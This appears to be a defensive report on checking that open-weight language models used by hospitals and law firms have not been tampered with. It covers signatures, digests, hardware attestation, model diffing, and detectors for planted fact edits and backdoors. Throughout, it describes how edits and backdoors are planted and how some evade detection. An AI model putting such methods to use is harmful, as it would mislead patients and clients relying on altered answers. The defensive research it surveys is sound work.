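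In NVIDIA's own example, the model is Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, but the signature is NVIDIA's. The version label, "bf16-tool-calling-fix", suggests that NVIDIA changed something, though perhaps not the weights. A successful check would therefore show that the hospital's copy matches NVIDIA's, but it might not match Meta's original. That may be acceptable, but the hospital should record which company it is trusting.

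Once the signature passes, software computes the digest of every file on the disk, and each digest must match the one in the signed list. The organisation should also look for files that are not on the list, since a folder can contain all the right files plus one that changes how the model behaves. IBM tells users to check, before they verify the signature, that nobody has added, removed or modified any files.

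The organisation should keep the approved copy in read-only storage, controlled by people who don't run the assistant day to day. RAND, a US research institute, recommends isolating stored weights partly to prevent tampering. The organisation should also store the signed list, the public key and the date of the check alongside the model. If a pharmacist later reports a strange answer, investigators can use these records to tell whether the file has changed since approval.

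Finally, the organisation has to confirm that the assistant loaded the approved copy. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends checking a signature right after download and again just before loading the model into memory. NVIDIA's start-up log records which version the software selected, which would reveal a mix-up such as a test version left in use. The log entry can't show whether someone has altered the file itself, so the system should also check the digests each time it starts. A monthly check could miss an altered file that someone swapped in before a restart and replaced with the original afterwards.

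Companies rarely keep records of how they alter downloaded models, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026). Cisco's toolkit helps establish whether two models have a common origin, which is useful when those records are missing. It can't replace checking that a copy matches the original release, because a model with one planted error has the same origin as the unedited model.

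### What the check has to cover

A change to another file can alter the assistant's answers even if every weight is correct.

| Component | What it does | What a change could do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Determine how the model turns input into output | Plant a wrong answer |
| Configuration | Describes the model's structure and default settings | Make answers less consistent |
| Tokenizer | Converts text into tokens and back | Make the model read or write a different word |
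| Chat template | Adds markers and sometimes instructions around each message | Tell the model to leave out warnings |
| Adapter | Adds a small set of extra weights to the base model | Alter answers while the base model still matches |
| Custom code | Runs when software loads or uses the model | Change the output or steal data |

*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) found custom code in 36,697 of about 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%, so most hospitals and law firms could refuse models that need it. But almost two-thirds of the models with custom code are for generating text, which is what legal and medical assistants do, so they may occasionally have to review custom code.

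The software that runs the model can also override the chat template and some settings. The organisation should therefore record the software's version, the settings and any standing instructions it adds to the prompt. The publisher's signature usually can't cover these, because the organisation or its supplier chose them.

### An example with 70 billion weights

At 16 bits, each weight takes up two bytes, so a model with 70 billion weights occupies

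70 billion × 2 bytes = 140 billion bytes

or about 140 GB. Some programs show this as 130 GB because they count slightly more than a billion bytes as a gigabyte. The difference isn't a sign of tampering.

Suppose the weights come in 30 files totalling 140 GB. If the hospital's computer can process 1 GB per second, computing all the digests takes a little over two minutes. With an old hard drive that reads 0.2 GB per second, it takes nearly 12 minutes. These speeds are assumptions, but realistic for ordinary equipment. By comparison, downloading the model over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about 19 minutes.

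The check can be faster still because the signed list has a separate digest for each file, so a computer with a fast drive can process several files at once. If a file doesn't match, the hospital knows which one and can download it again before suspecting tampering, since an interrupted download would also cause a mismatch.

If someone changed one of the 70 billion weights, the digest of the file containing it would no longer match, but the other 29 would still match. The hospital would know that the file differed from the original, but not what the change does. To find out, it would have to compare the file with the original or compare the two models' answers. Harmless changes, such as saving the same weights in a different file format, also produce different digests.

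### How many publishers sign their models?

There appears to be no published count of the major publishers that sign their models in 2026. The clearest case is NVIDIA, which has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to the Coalition for Secure AI. These include models from other developers, as the Llama example shows.

IBM signs its Granite language models but still describes signing as experimental. Crouse (2025), in *IBM Releases Open-Source Granite 4.0 Generative AI*, reports IBM's claim that these were the first models to be both signed and certified under ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI. The claim must rest on having both, because NVIDIA was already signing models by then. Red Hat, a software company owned by IBM, provides instructions for checking its own signed package of a Granite model.

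These cases show that signing is practical for large companies, but not how common it is. Finding out would mean trying to verify each of the most-downloaded models, since a publisher may announce signatures but leave some releases unsigned. A hospital that wants to use Qwen or DeepSeek should look for a signature on the particular release, and ask the developer for digests if there isn't one.

Infosecurity Magazine reports that NVIDIA is expected to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. NVIDIA could then encourage model signing on a much larger site, but many users would depend on one company for both the repository and the signatures.

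The Coalition for Secure AI's paper recommends that anyone who fine-tunes a model sign the new version and link it to the earlier signatures. Two of the paper's five editors work at Thomson Reuters, which builds legal assistants. The company's public account of how it built Thomson doesn't mention whether it followed this recommendation, so law firms should ask.

### The Microsoft and NVIDIA guidance

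Microsoft and NVIDIA published a joint paper in October 2026 advising companies that run open-weight models. Scovetta (2026) announced it on Microsoft's security blog on 16 October in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. According to Help Net Security, the paper divides the risks into five categories and 30 more specific types. The categories are cybersecurity, data protection, content, interaction between people and AI, and bias.

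A company should "establish provenance before behavior" by using signatures to confirm that it has the published file before it tests how the model behaves. The paper explains that "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." Checking the file first also saves work, because a hospital that spends weeks testing a model and then discovers that it has the wrong file has to start again.

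If a model has no signature, the companies advise recording its integrity as an open risk. A hospital could write that the developer doesn't sign the model, that the digests matched those on the repository's page on a certain date, and that an intruder could have changed both the model files and the published digests. It would also name someone to ask the developer for a signature and set a date to review the risk. The advice doesn't require the hospital to reject the model, since rejecting unsigned models would leave it with few to choose from if few developers sign theirs.

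NVIDIA has some interest in this advice because it signs the models in its own catalogue, but a hospital could follow the advice with any publisher's keys. The paper also recommends watching for changes to the repositories that distribute a model, because the signature on an old release still passes verification even if the publisher later withdraws that release over a serious fault.

On 1 December, NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, a set of tools developed with Microsoft and others. According to Infosecurity Magazine, they can be used to evaluate models, retrain them to reduce risks, and detect problems. The tools could help with the behavioural tests that follow the file check, but a good score would not show that a hospital's copy matches the original release.

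### Can the hardware confirm which model is running?

A law firm that uses a supplier's assistant can't inspect the supplier's servers, but hardware attestation could give it some evidence of what those servers are running. A special processor measures the software as it starts, usually by computing digests, and signs the result with a key protected inside the chip. The firm, or someone it trusts, then compares the measurement with the approved one. If the measurement includes the model files, it can show which weights the server loaded.

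Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes a system from the company OPAQUE that uses attestation for a slightly different purpose, to control which servers can decrypt a model's weights. A developer gives a customer encrypted weights. When the customer's server starts, it requests a single-use challenge, and the hardware signs this together with a measurement of the running software. A separate service checks the signatures and releases the decryption key only if everything matches. The single-use challenge prevents the server from reusing an old, valid answer.

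OPAQUE designed the system mainly to protect developers from customers, but a hospital or law firm could use the same kind of evidence to check a supplier. OPAQUE reports running the exchange on NVIDIA, AMD and Intel hardware. The 91 public tests are less informative about real machines because they use artificial evidence and skip the cryptographic check of the graphics processor.

Attestation also depends on the chip's key staying secret. Researchers have extracted secrets from such chips through physical attacks, and a signature made with a stolen key looks the same as a genuine one. A supplier has physical access to its own servers, so this weakness matters more when a customer distrusts the supplier than when the customer is worried about an outside hacker. Even when attestation works, it shows only which model is running, so an approved model with a planted fault would pass.

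### What a match proves

If the signature is valid for the expected key, every file matches the signed list, and the assistant loaded those files, the organisation knows that it is running exactly what the key's holder signed. Nobody has changed the files since then, whether at the repository, at a supplier or on the organisation's own server. For a hospital worried about the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a valid signature from the developer would be much better evidence than the repository's assurance that it found no tampering.

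A copy can match the signed release even if a thief uploaded that release. Nesbitt (2026) points out in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* that when a software repository signs what it receives, a release uploaded with a stolen access token is signed just like a genuine one. A signature from the developer's own key is stronger because the thief needs that key too, but a thief who has both can still upload a release that passes the hospital's check.

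An edit made before signing would also pass the check. In the SolarWinds attack, which became public in 2020, intruders added malicious code to a software update before the company signed it, so customers received it with a valid signature. Google (2025) warns that an insider or intruder could alter a model's weights as it moves between stages of development. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore recommends signing a model when training ends and again at publication. The two digests would differ if someone changed the model in between.

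More detailed records can help investigators even when they don't prevent an attack. Nesbitt describes a December 2024 attack on Ultralytics, a company that makes AI software for analysing images. The first malicious releases came from the project's genuine release process, so they carried valid attestations, which are signed records of where a file came from. Later releases, uploaded with a stolen token, had none. A user who trusted any release with a valid attestation would have accepted the first batch, but investigators could use the difference to work out how the attackers had published each batch.

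The check would also miss faults from poisoned training data and ordinary mistakes, such as a dose that the model learned from an outdated textbook. A "clean baseline" is therefore only a copy that has not been altered since release.

The match also applies only to the files the publisher signed, not to a 4-bit copy that someone made from them. Whoever made the copy could sign it, but *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* points out that a dishonest converter could sign a backdoored file just as easily. The signature would show who made the file, but the hospital would still need another way to compare it with the original.

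### Could open training records narrow the gap?

If a developer published all its training data, code and settings, outsiders could look for faults that a signature can't reveal, such as false statements about a drug in the data or an unexplained round of fine-tuning before release. IBM says it discloses Granite's training data sources and methods, which is more than many developers do. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that only 7.1% of 1.92 million models on Hugging Face listed any training datasets in their metadata, and only 29.6% named a base model.

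The base model matters because, as Cisco (2026) notes, a publisher's name doesn't necessarily identify everything that went into a model. A company could publish every document it used for fine-tuning and still know little about the data used to train the model it started from. Thomson Reuters, which started from Qwen, is in roughly this position.

Even complete records of the training data would be hard to search. Alber and colleagues poisoned 0.001% of their training tokens, which would be 100 million tokens in a collection of 10 trillion. A search for known falsehoods might find some of them, but false medical text can look much like an honest mistake or an outdated article.

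The strongest check would be to repeat the training and see whether it gives the same weights. Software developers already do something similar. More than 96% of the packages in a recent version of Debian, a free operating system, give identical files when someone rebuilds them, according to *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*. Repeating the training of a large language model would cost far more, and small rounding differences between machines would usually lead to different weights. The two models would then give some different answers even if nobody had tampered with the original, so a single wrong drug dose in an answer would not prove tampering.

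Repeating only the last round of fine-tuning is much more realistic, because it can take hours instead of months. If the developer published the starting weights, the data and the exact settings, an outside laboratory could check whether that round produces the released model. This would not show what happened earlier, but it could reveal an edit made just before release, which a signature on the finished model would not.

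## How can a fine-tuned or compressed model be compared with its original?

Compressing or fine-tuning a model changes its digest, so comparing digests can't show whether someone also edited the weights to change a drug dose. Comparing the new file with a clean baseline can still help, but the method depends on whether the model was compressed or fine-tuned. Compression follows fixed rules, so investigators can compress the clean original the same way and compare the results. Fine-tuning is much harder to repeat exactly, so they usually have to subtract the original weights from the new ones and work out what the differences do.

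Suppliers can make a fine-tuned model easier to compare with its original by keeping the fine-tuning in a separate adapter file. The base model's files should then still match the publisher's digests, so only the adapter needs to be examined. Merging the adapter into the base model changes those files, so a customer who wants to check them should ask for the two separately.

### Repeating the compression

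The strongest check on a compressed model is to compress the clean baseline again with the same tool and settings, then compare the result with the file in use. If all the weights are identical, the file is an unaltered conversion of that baseline.

By that point the hospital has made its own compressed copy and could use that instead. The comparison matters more when staff have already relied on the old file and need to know whether its advice was sound, or when a customer wants to check a supplier's work.

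*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* tested how often outsiders can repeat a conversion. The researchers tried to reproduce eight files that one popular converter had made by compressing each of four Qwen models to roughly 4 bits and roughly 8 bits. The converter had published the full-precision weights and named the version of the tool. Using only the information on the description pages, the researchers reproduced one of the eight. After adding a missing setting, the precision used for each part of the model, they reproduced seven on a computer with an ordinary x86 processor. The description pages omitted this setting, but the researchers could read it from the compressed file.

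On a computer with an ARM processor, they also had to turn off a shortcut that combines a multiplication and an addition into one step, because it rounds slightly differently and so changes some of the stored weights. Even then, they matched only five of the eight files on that computer. Two of the other three differed only in how the file stored blocks of zeros, so their weights were numerically equal. Turning off the shortcut made no measurable difference to the quality of the one small model they checked.

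The eighth file came from an older version of the tool, whose output also depended on the processor's instruction set. None of the six set-ups the researchers tried reproduced it. A hospital with an old compressed file may therefore be unable to check it this way, even if whoever converted it was honest and helpful.

Calibration can also make a conversion hard to reproduce. Some tools first run the model on sample text to find which weights matter most, then round those weights more carefully. When the researchers repeated this step with the same text, none of the 186 sets of results matched exactly. The results typically differed by only about 0.005%, but that was enough to change 141 of the model's 335 blocks of weights. Anyone who wants to repeat a conversion exactly therefore needs the converter's calibration file, not just the sample text.

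By contrast, the same program on the same machine gave identical results in all ten runs of each of 16 set-ups. A supplier that saves its program, settings and calibration file should therefore be able to reproduce its own conversion years later. It should compare the weights separately from the rest of the file, because the tool may also record where the calibration file was stored on the converter's computer. The chat template and tokenizer need a separate check.

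A mismatch is hard to interpret if nobody knows how the converter built the file. A statistical test meant to tell harmless rounding differences from tampering caught random changes spread over more than about 0.2% of the weights, but missed a small targeted edit. A hospital therefore shouldn't accept a file just because it is nearly identical to the one it expected.

Even with a perfect match, the hospital should test the compressed model's answers as well as the original's, because someone could prepare full-precision weights whose fault appears only after compression.

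### Subtracting the weights

A supplier may not want to share the data that others would need to repeat its fine-tuning. Investigators who have both sets of weights can still calculate the weight difference for each matrix:

ΔW = W(deployed) − W(original)

An auditor subtracts the original model's weights from the downloaded model's to get the difference, ΔW, after expanding any compressed values back to ordinary numbers. If a matrix is unchanged, every entry of its ΔW is zero. If someone made a single ROME edit and nothing else changed, ΔW is zero everywhere except in one matrix, where it has rank one, so the edit is obvious.

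It is harder to see when legitimate changes cover it. Singular values can help, because they separate a change with a consistent pattern from many small unrelated ones. Any matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one pieces:

ΔW = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + s₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each v is a pattern in the layer's input, and the matching u is the direction in which the output changes when that pattern is present. All the u's and v's have length one. The singular values s₁, s₂ and so on, listed from largest to smallest, give the strength of each change. The total norm measures the overall size of the difference. It is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, which equals the square root of the sum of the squared entries of the difference matrix.

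Suppose a matrix has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, and every weight has changed by an independent random amount with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Rounding errors from compression are roughly like this. There are 4,096² weights, so the total norm is about

√(4,096² × σ²) = 4,096σ

The largest singular value is much smaller, because random changes don't line up. For a square matrix with n rows it is about 2σ√n, as Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, explain. Here that is

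2 × σ × √4,096 = 128σ

Now suppose someone has also made a rank-one edit with a norm of 200σ. The total norm becomes

√(4,096² + 200²) × σ ≈ 4,101σ

which is an increase of about 0.1%. Spread over the whole matrix, the edit changes a typical weight by only about a twentieth of σ, so nobody would find it by looking at the weights one at a time. But the edit pushes in a single direction, and the largest singular value rises to about

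(200 + 4,096/200) × σ ≈ 220σ

The table gives the same calculation for edits of other sizes.

| Norm of the edit | Total norm of the difference | Largest singular value |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 4,096σ | 128σ |
| 50σ | 4,096σ | 128σ |
| 100σ | 4,097σ | 141σ |
| 200σ | 4,101σ | 220σ |
| 400σ | 4,115σ | 410σ |

*Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the general rule that a signal separates from random noise only above a certain strength. In this example the threshold is 64σ, where σ is the noise level, so an edit of 50σ stays hidden. Coarser compression increases σ, so an edit that is detectable in an 8-bit copy could be hidden in a 4-bit one.

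Finding the edit's direction could also help show what the edit does. An investigator could run a list of drug names through the original model, multiply each name's key by the suspicious piece of ΔW, and rank the drugs by how much their outputs change. The edited drug should rank at or near the top. This follows from ROME's formula but would need testing on real edits, particularly those made by other methods.

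### Fine-tuning has large directions of its own

The example is too favourable for a fine-tuned model, because the changes made by fine-tuning aren't random. In one matrix of a fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, Abro and Tahir found 30 singular values that stood out and 3,042 that looked like noise. They attribute the 30 to what the model had learned from its new task. A malicious edit could add another, and its size wouldn't distinguish it from the rest. The model has well over a hundred such matrices, so if the others are similar, investigators would have to explain thousands of singular values that stand out.

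Abro and Tahir aimed to repair abilities that fine-tuning had damaged. Their method removes the part of the difference that looks like noise and keeps the large directions. This worked fairly well for repair, but a hospital shouldn't use it to clean a suspect model, because it would keep any edit large enough to stand out.

An adapter is easier to check because its design limits the number of directions it can add to each matrix. An adapter of rank 8 can add at most eight. If a supplier says it made no other changes, a ninth large singular value means the supplier's account is incomplete. A change in a layer that the supplier says it left alone also needs an explanation. A dishonest supplier could still train the fault into the adapter itself.

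It is also easier to compare models one step apart than several steps apart. For example, subtracting Qwen's weights from Thomson's would mix the changes that produced Snowdon with those Thomson Reuters made later. If each party keeps the weights it received and the weights it passed on, an investigator can examine each step separately.

### Working out what the changes do

Researchers have developed several methods, called model diffing, for finding what a model learned between two versions. None of the experiments described here tested a single-fact edit like ROME's. One included false facts, but planted them through extensive training, and the others concerned backdoors or broad changes in behaviour. The methods may therefore detect a changed drug dose or legal deadline less often than the reported success rates suggest.

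In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) use the largest directions of ΔW to monitor a model while people use it. Their method, WeightWatch, takes 20 directions from each of two matrices in every layer and records how strongly ordinary prompts activate them. It then flags any prompt or answer whose activations fall outside the usual range. They tested it on models with backdoors that made them comply with harmful requests. It flagged between 56% and 100% of the conversations that contained the trigger, depending on the backdoor, and wrongly flagged at most about 1% of ordinary ones.

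An assistant that answers 1,000 questions a day could therefore have about ten false alarms a day at first. The number should fall as the monitor processes more ordinary questions, because it widens its normal range after each alarm. But the wider range could also make it miss a trigger it flagged the first time. Because the method monitors inputs, it can't find a backdoor before anyone uses the trigger.

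WeightWatch's results were less consistent for models trained to forget a topic, a change that is a little closer to a factual edit. It flagged 91% of questions about Harry Potter for a model trained to forget the books, but only 36% of questions about hazardous biology and hacking for a model trained to forget those subjects.

Another approach is to compare the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran the original and fine-tuned models on the opening words of 10,000 unrelated texts and averaged the differences in activations. They then translated the average into words and used it to push the fine-tuned model's answers further in the same direction. They call this method the Activation Difference Lens.

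The study covered 33 fine-tuned models, including 20 trained on documents full of false facts and others trained to give bad medical or financial advice. An AI agent that could see the results and ask the models five questions identified the general subject of the training in 91% of cases. An agent that could ask 50 questions but could not see the results identified it in only 39%.

The agent identified the general subject of the training much more easily than the details. For a model with false beliefs about baking, the agent could pass by saying that the training was about baking, without noticing that the model now recommended an oven temperature of 450 degrees. It gave a fairly detailed description in 30% of cases. Even the general subject could help a hospital. If the comparison suggests that someone trained a supposedly unmodified model on blood thinners, pharmacists know which doses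 to check first.

Mixing ordinary text into the training weakened the traces. With equal amounts of ordinary text and false documents, the agents no longer reliably identified even the subject. Fine-tuning on a broad range of conversations left little or no trace. A planted fault inside a large legal training set might be similarly hard to find, and a direct edit to one fact might not leave this kind of trace.

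Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* compares outputs instead. Before choosing each word, a language model gives every possible word a score, called a logit. The method exaggerates the difference between the two models' scores:

amplified = after + α × (after − before)

Here "before" and "after" are the original and changed models' scores, and α sets how much to exaggerate the difference between them. Suppose only two answers are possible, and the change has raised the chance of a wrong dose from 0.1% to 1%. With α = 1, the amplified model gives the wrong dose about 9% of the time, so testers would need far fewer attempts to see it.

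Goodfire fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad, and asked it for help with an unhappy marriage. About 1 in 10,000 answers were harmful, compared with about 1 in 30 with amplification. The method also exposed a backdoor without its trigger, by raising the frequency of the hidden response from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 50. This worked because the hidden response already appeared occasionally in ordinary conversations, which might not happen with a better-made backdoor.

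Amplification could be useful for factual edits because ROME often fails when someone rewords the question. The planted answer may then be more likely than before without being the most likely, and amplification might raise it enough to appear. The tester would still have to ask about the right drug. An amplified model also exaggerates how often a fault occurs, so testers should confirm any wrong answer on the model the hospital uses.

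The largest changes made by fine-tuning may not be the ones that most affect a model's behavior. An exploratory experiment in August 2026 tested a Qwen model with 7 billion weights that had been fine-tuned to give bad medical advice. Only 3 of its 36 answers to test questions were safe, compared with 30 for the original model. When the experimenter copied activations from the original into 17 small parts of the fine-tuned model, 27 answers were safe. These were not the parts that fine-tuning had changed most, and if anything, they tended slightly to be parts it had changed less. The experiment was small and an AI system judged the answers, so it only suggests that small changes shouldn't be ignored.

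Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin published the most direct comparison of these approaches, *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, in November 2026. They gave a recent Qwen model with 4 billion weights five backdoors, including one that made it bring up whales. Each method then produced a ranked list of words that might describe the hidden behaviour. The best method used the weight difference and ranked a relevant word in its top ten in 11 of 12 tests.

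The researchers knew which words to look for, but a real investigator would have to notice "whale" in a list that also contains words like "the" and "for". They therefore use the ranking to compare methods and don't claim to have built a detector.

Zhong and Raghunathan also tried to hide the backdoors. Comparing outputs ranked a whale word first for the ordinary backdoor, but 8,582nd after they trained the model to leave no trace in normal conversations. The best weight-based method still ranked it first. Other changes hid backdoors from the weight-based methods but not from the methods that compare activations or outputs. For example, rearranging a model's weights without changing its answers makes almost every part of ΔW look large, though they point out that the overall difference would then be suspiciously large. No single method withstood everything they tried, so a careful investigator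 would use more than one.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control for each backdoor, using the same prompts but normal answers. These controls exposed some false alarms. In one test, words about refusing requests ranked just as high for the harmless control as for the backdoored model. The comparison showed that fine-tuning had affected refusals, but not that a trigger could switch them off.

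A supplier could use the same idea by fine-tuning a clean baseline on its approved data and comparing the result with the model it plans to sell. The two models won't be identical, but a large direction that appears only in the model for sale would be worth investigating. This roughly doubles the cost of fine-tuning, which may be reasonable for a model that thousands of lawyers will use.

### Does an organisation's own fine-tuning remove an inherited edit?

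Training a model on a hospital's own trusted data sometimes overwrites faults already in the model, but not reliably enough to count as a safeguard.

In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) planted facts in several models, fine-tuned the models on unrelated questions and checked which facts remained. The table shows the results for 100 edits made with MEMIT, which makes many edits at once.

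| Model | Success rate before fine-tuning | After training an adapter | After fine-tuning all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 99% | 89% | 98% |
| GPT-2 XL | 80% | 58% | 81% |
| Llama-2 | 86% | 76% | 23% |

Fine-tuning all the weights removed most of the edits from Llama-2 but almost none from the other two models, so a hospital would have trouble predicting whether fine-tuning would remove an edit from its own model. The models are also old, and 100 edits is far more than someone would need to plant a fault. Adapter training removed a smaller share of the edits from GPT-J and GPT-2 XL when there were fewer of them, so a single edit might be even more likely to survive.

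Removing an edit doesn't necessarily restore the right answer. In one of Cheng and colleagues' examples, an edit changed the model's answer about where an artist worked from Paris to Philadelphia. After fine-tuning, the model answered "London". If an edit changed a drug dose, the fine-tuned model could similarly give a dose that is neither the planted one nor the correct one.

Fine-tuning can even make a failed edit work. The researchers tried to edit a model to give an actress's native language as English instead of French, but the edited model answered "United States". It said "English" only after the unrelated fine-tuning. They suggest that other edits had interfered with this one and that fine-tuning removed those edits. A hospital that tests a downloaded model only before fine-tuning it could therefore miss a fault that appears afterwards.

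Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, used ROME to plant facts one at a time, which is closer to a targeted attack. In most of their tests, fine-tuning erased more of the planted facts than of the facts the model had learned in its original training. But ROME's edits survived better when the new training data consisted of short factual statements like the edits. A firm that trains its assistant on brief statements of law might therefore preserve a planted deadline, although nobody has tested this.

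Backdoors can also survive retraining. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) studied one triggered by the length of the input. After the researchers retrained the model to sort news articles, the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The model sorted 91.55% of the articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for a model that had no backdoor before retraining, so its accuracy was not a useful warning sign. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* suggests checking whether a model behaves differently when the same request is longer or shorter. This is a sensible test for legal assistants, which often read long documents.

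*BadBone* (2026) describes a backdoor that stays inactive until someone adapts the model. The experiments used image models and a lightweight form of customisation called prompt learning, so the results may not apply to fine-tuned language models. Before customisation, the trigger worked no more often than on a clean model. Afterwards, it worked nearly 99% of the time in standard tests, according to Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model*. Most of the altered models had also passed existing security scans. There is no record of anyone using this attack outside a laboratory.

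An organisation that plans to fine-tune should therefore start from a clean baseline, even if it expects to change every weight. It should repeat its tests after the last round of training or compression, because its staff will use the resulting version. It should also keep its data and settings so that it can redo the fine-tuning on a clean baseline if it finds it started from an altered copy.

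## What can be detected without an original to compare with?

Sometimes nobody can supply a clean original. The developer may have withdrawn the release, leaving only copies that other people have handled. The model's page may not name its parent model, which is common on Hugging Face. Or a supplier may keep its weights secret and only let customers query the model.

A hospital that kept the developer's signed list of digests can still check its copy of a withdrawn release, because the signature doesn't depend on the download page. If a model's parent is undeclared, Cisco's toolkit may help identify it, and the hospital can then look for an authentic copy of the parent. Customers who can't get the weights have fewer options, since most detection methods need them. The supplier could run those methods itself, but the customer would have to trust the result.

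Without an original, investigators have to look for signs of tampering in the suspect model alone. Researchers have done this quite successfully, though mostly on small or old models and when they already knew what kind of tampering to look for.

### Signs of an edited fact

An edited model often gives the planted answer an unusually high probability. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues used this to tell edited facts from facts learned in training in *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2025). They asked GPT-2 XL and GPT-J about each fact, then recorded the probabilities of the 1,000 most likely next tokens and the last layer's internal values. A simple classifier learned the difference from 126 facts, half of them edited.

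The classifier's F1 score combines the share of edited facts it caught with the share of its flags that were correct. Guessing would score about 50%. The classifier scored 91% to 98% on ROME edits, but as low as 54% on edits made with MEND, which uses a second neural network to calculate the weight changes.

The user has to supply the facts to check and know the editing method and the base model, so that they can make practice edits to train the classifier. The classifier still worked almost as well on a version of GPT-2 XL that had been further trained to follow instructions, scoring 95% on ROME edits. But Youssef and colleagues left out facts planted by fine-tuning, a method an attacker could easily use instead.

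The clue may also be fainter in newer models. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) compared the probability of the original answer before a ROME edit with the probability of the planted answer after it. In GPT-2 XL, the averages were 4.5% before and 87% after. In Llama-3.2, they were about 0.002% and 0.02%, a difference that is much harder to distinguish from the normal variation between facts.

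Suppose a hospital checks 3,000 drug facts, one of which has been edited. If the classifier was tested on equal numbers of edited and unedited facts, its best result corresponds to wrongly flagging about 1.4% of the unedited ones. The hospital would get about 41 false alarms and probably one real one. Pharmacists could look up all 42, but software could compare all 3,000 answers with a drug database without the classifier. The classifier would be more useful after someone finds a wrong answer, to help determine whether it was an ordinary mistake or a later edit.

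### Reading and removing an edit

A second method doesn't need a list of facts. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) retrained one layer of a model to output the planted answer when given an edited matrix and a fixed, meaningless input. After training on 600 known ROME edits, it output the planted answer for 99% of new edits in GPT-2 XL, 96% in Llama 3 and 91% in Qwen2.5.

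This method gives the planted answer but not the question. A law firm might learn that someone had planted "twelve" without learning which deadline it belonged to. The researchers separately tried to predict which of 30 kinds of fact had been edited, and were right 65% of the time for GPT-2 XL but only 27% for Llama 3. The planted answers were mostly names, such as those of cities and companies, so nobody knows how well the method would work on drug doses.

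There is also the practical problem that the researchers made the 600 practice edits to an unedited model, which a hospital in this situation doesn't have. The hospital could perhaps make practice edits to the suspect copy instead, but the researchers didn't test that.

They also found a way to remove edits without any training. Singular values, which can split a weight difference into rank-one pieces, can split a single matrix in the same way. An edit that overpowers the original answer tends to sit in the strongest pieces, so the method subtracts the first k of them from the edited matrix W′:

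W(repaired) = W′ − (s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + sₖuₖvₖᵀ)

Removing one piece restored the original next word for 87% of edits in GPT-2 XL but only 5% in Llama 3. Removing more pieces raised those rates to 94% and 80%, while the rate for Qwen2.5 never exceeded 63%. The researchers chose the best number of pieces to remove by checking against the original answers, so a hospital without those answers would have to guess the number.

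The table shows the range of results across the models the researchers tested. The last column gives the best result for each model.

| Editing method | Recognising edited facts (F1) | Naming the planted answer | Restoring the original answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 91–98% | 91–99% | 63–94% |
| MEMIT | 74–89% | 66–91% | 55–75% |
| MEND | 54–81% | over 99% | over 70% |
| MALMEN | 62–76% | not tested | not tested |
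| AlphaEdit | not tested | 2–3% | 64–81% |

MALMEN, like MEND, uses a second network. AlphaEdit is a newer method related to ROME and designed to disturb the model's other knowledge less. Youssef and colleagues think tracing fails on AlphaEdit because the planted answer is less dominant. If they are right, tracing may get harder as editing methods improve, even if nobody designs them to avoid detection.

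As with fine-tuning, removing a planted answer can leave another wrong one. In one example, an edit changed Llama 3's answer about a singer's citizenship from Canada to Belgium, and after the repair the model answered "the United States". So a hospital can't rely on this method to make a suspect model safe for patients. The hospital could use the method to find questions worth checking, by asking the model about each drug before and after the repair and looking up any answer that changes. That use is untested, and the repair might change many answers that nobody had tampered with.

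A related test needs no facts. The researchers gave models 100 unrelated texts and counted how many different continuations each text produced as they removed up to 15 components from one matrix. GPT-J gave an average of 2.46 continuations if they had edited the matrix and 1.37 if they hadn't. For Llama 3 the gap was smaller, 1.84 against 1.36. An investigator would still have to know what count is normal for the model.

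Holmov and colleagues offer a partial explanation for why such repairs work. They searched for a single set of weights that many different edits depend on. Setting these weights, usually under 10% of an edited layer, to zero reversed 68% to 82% of edits not used in the search. ROME and MEMIT therefore seem to suppress the original fact rather than erase it. The result also suggests that edits to different facts share a recognisable structure, although the group has not yet built a detector based on it.

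### Signs of a backdoor in the weights

Reading the weights avoids having to guess a backdoor's trigger.

Adapters are the easiest case because an adapter file contains only the change to the model's weights, so the original isn't needed to isolate it. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for LoRAs, a common type of adapter. The detector calculates 20 numbers from one layer, including how strongly a single direction dominates the change. For each of three model families, it correctly classified all 100 test adapters, of which 50 were harmless and 50 backdoored.

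The detector flagged none of the 50 harmless adapters, but its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 6%. The test was also easy because the same two triggers appeared in the training and test adapters. The detector needed 400 harmless and 100 backdoored examples for each family, and the researchers assumed that the attacker wasn't trying to evade it. The models had only 2 to 3 billion weights. Khilar cites another weights-only detector that separated good from bad perfectly at 1.5 billion weights but did only a little better than chance at 7 billion.

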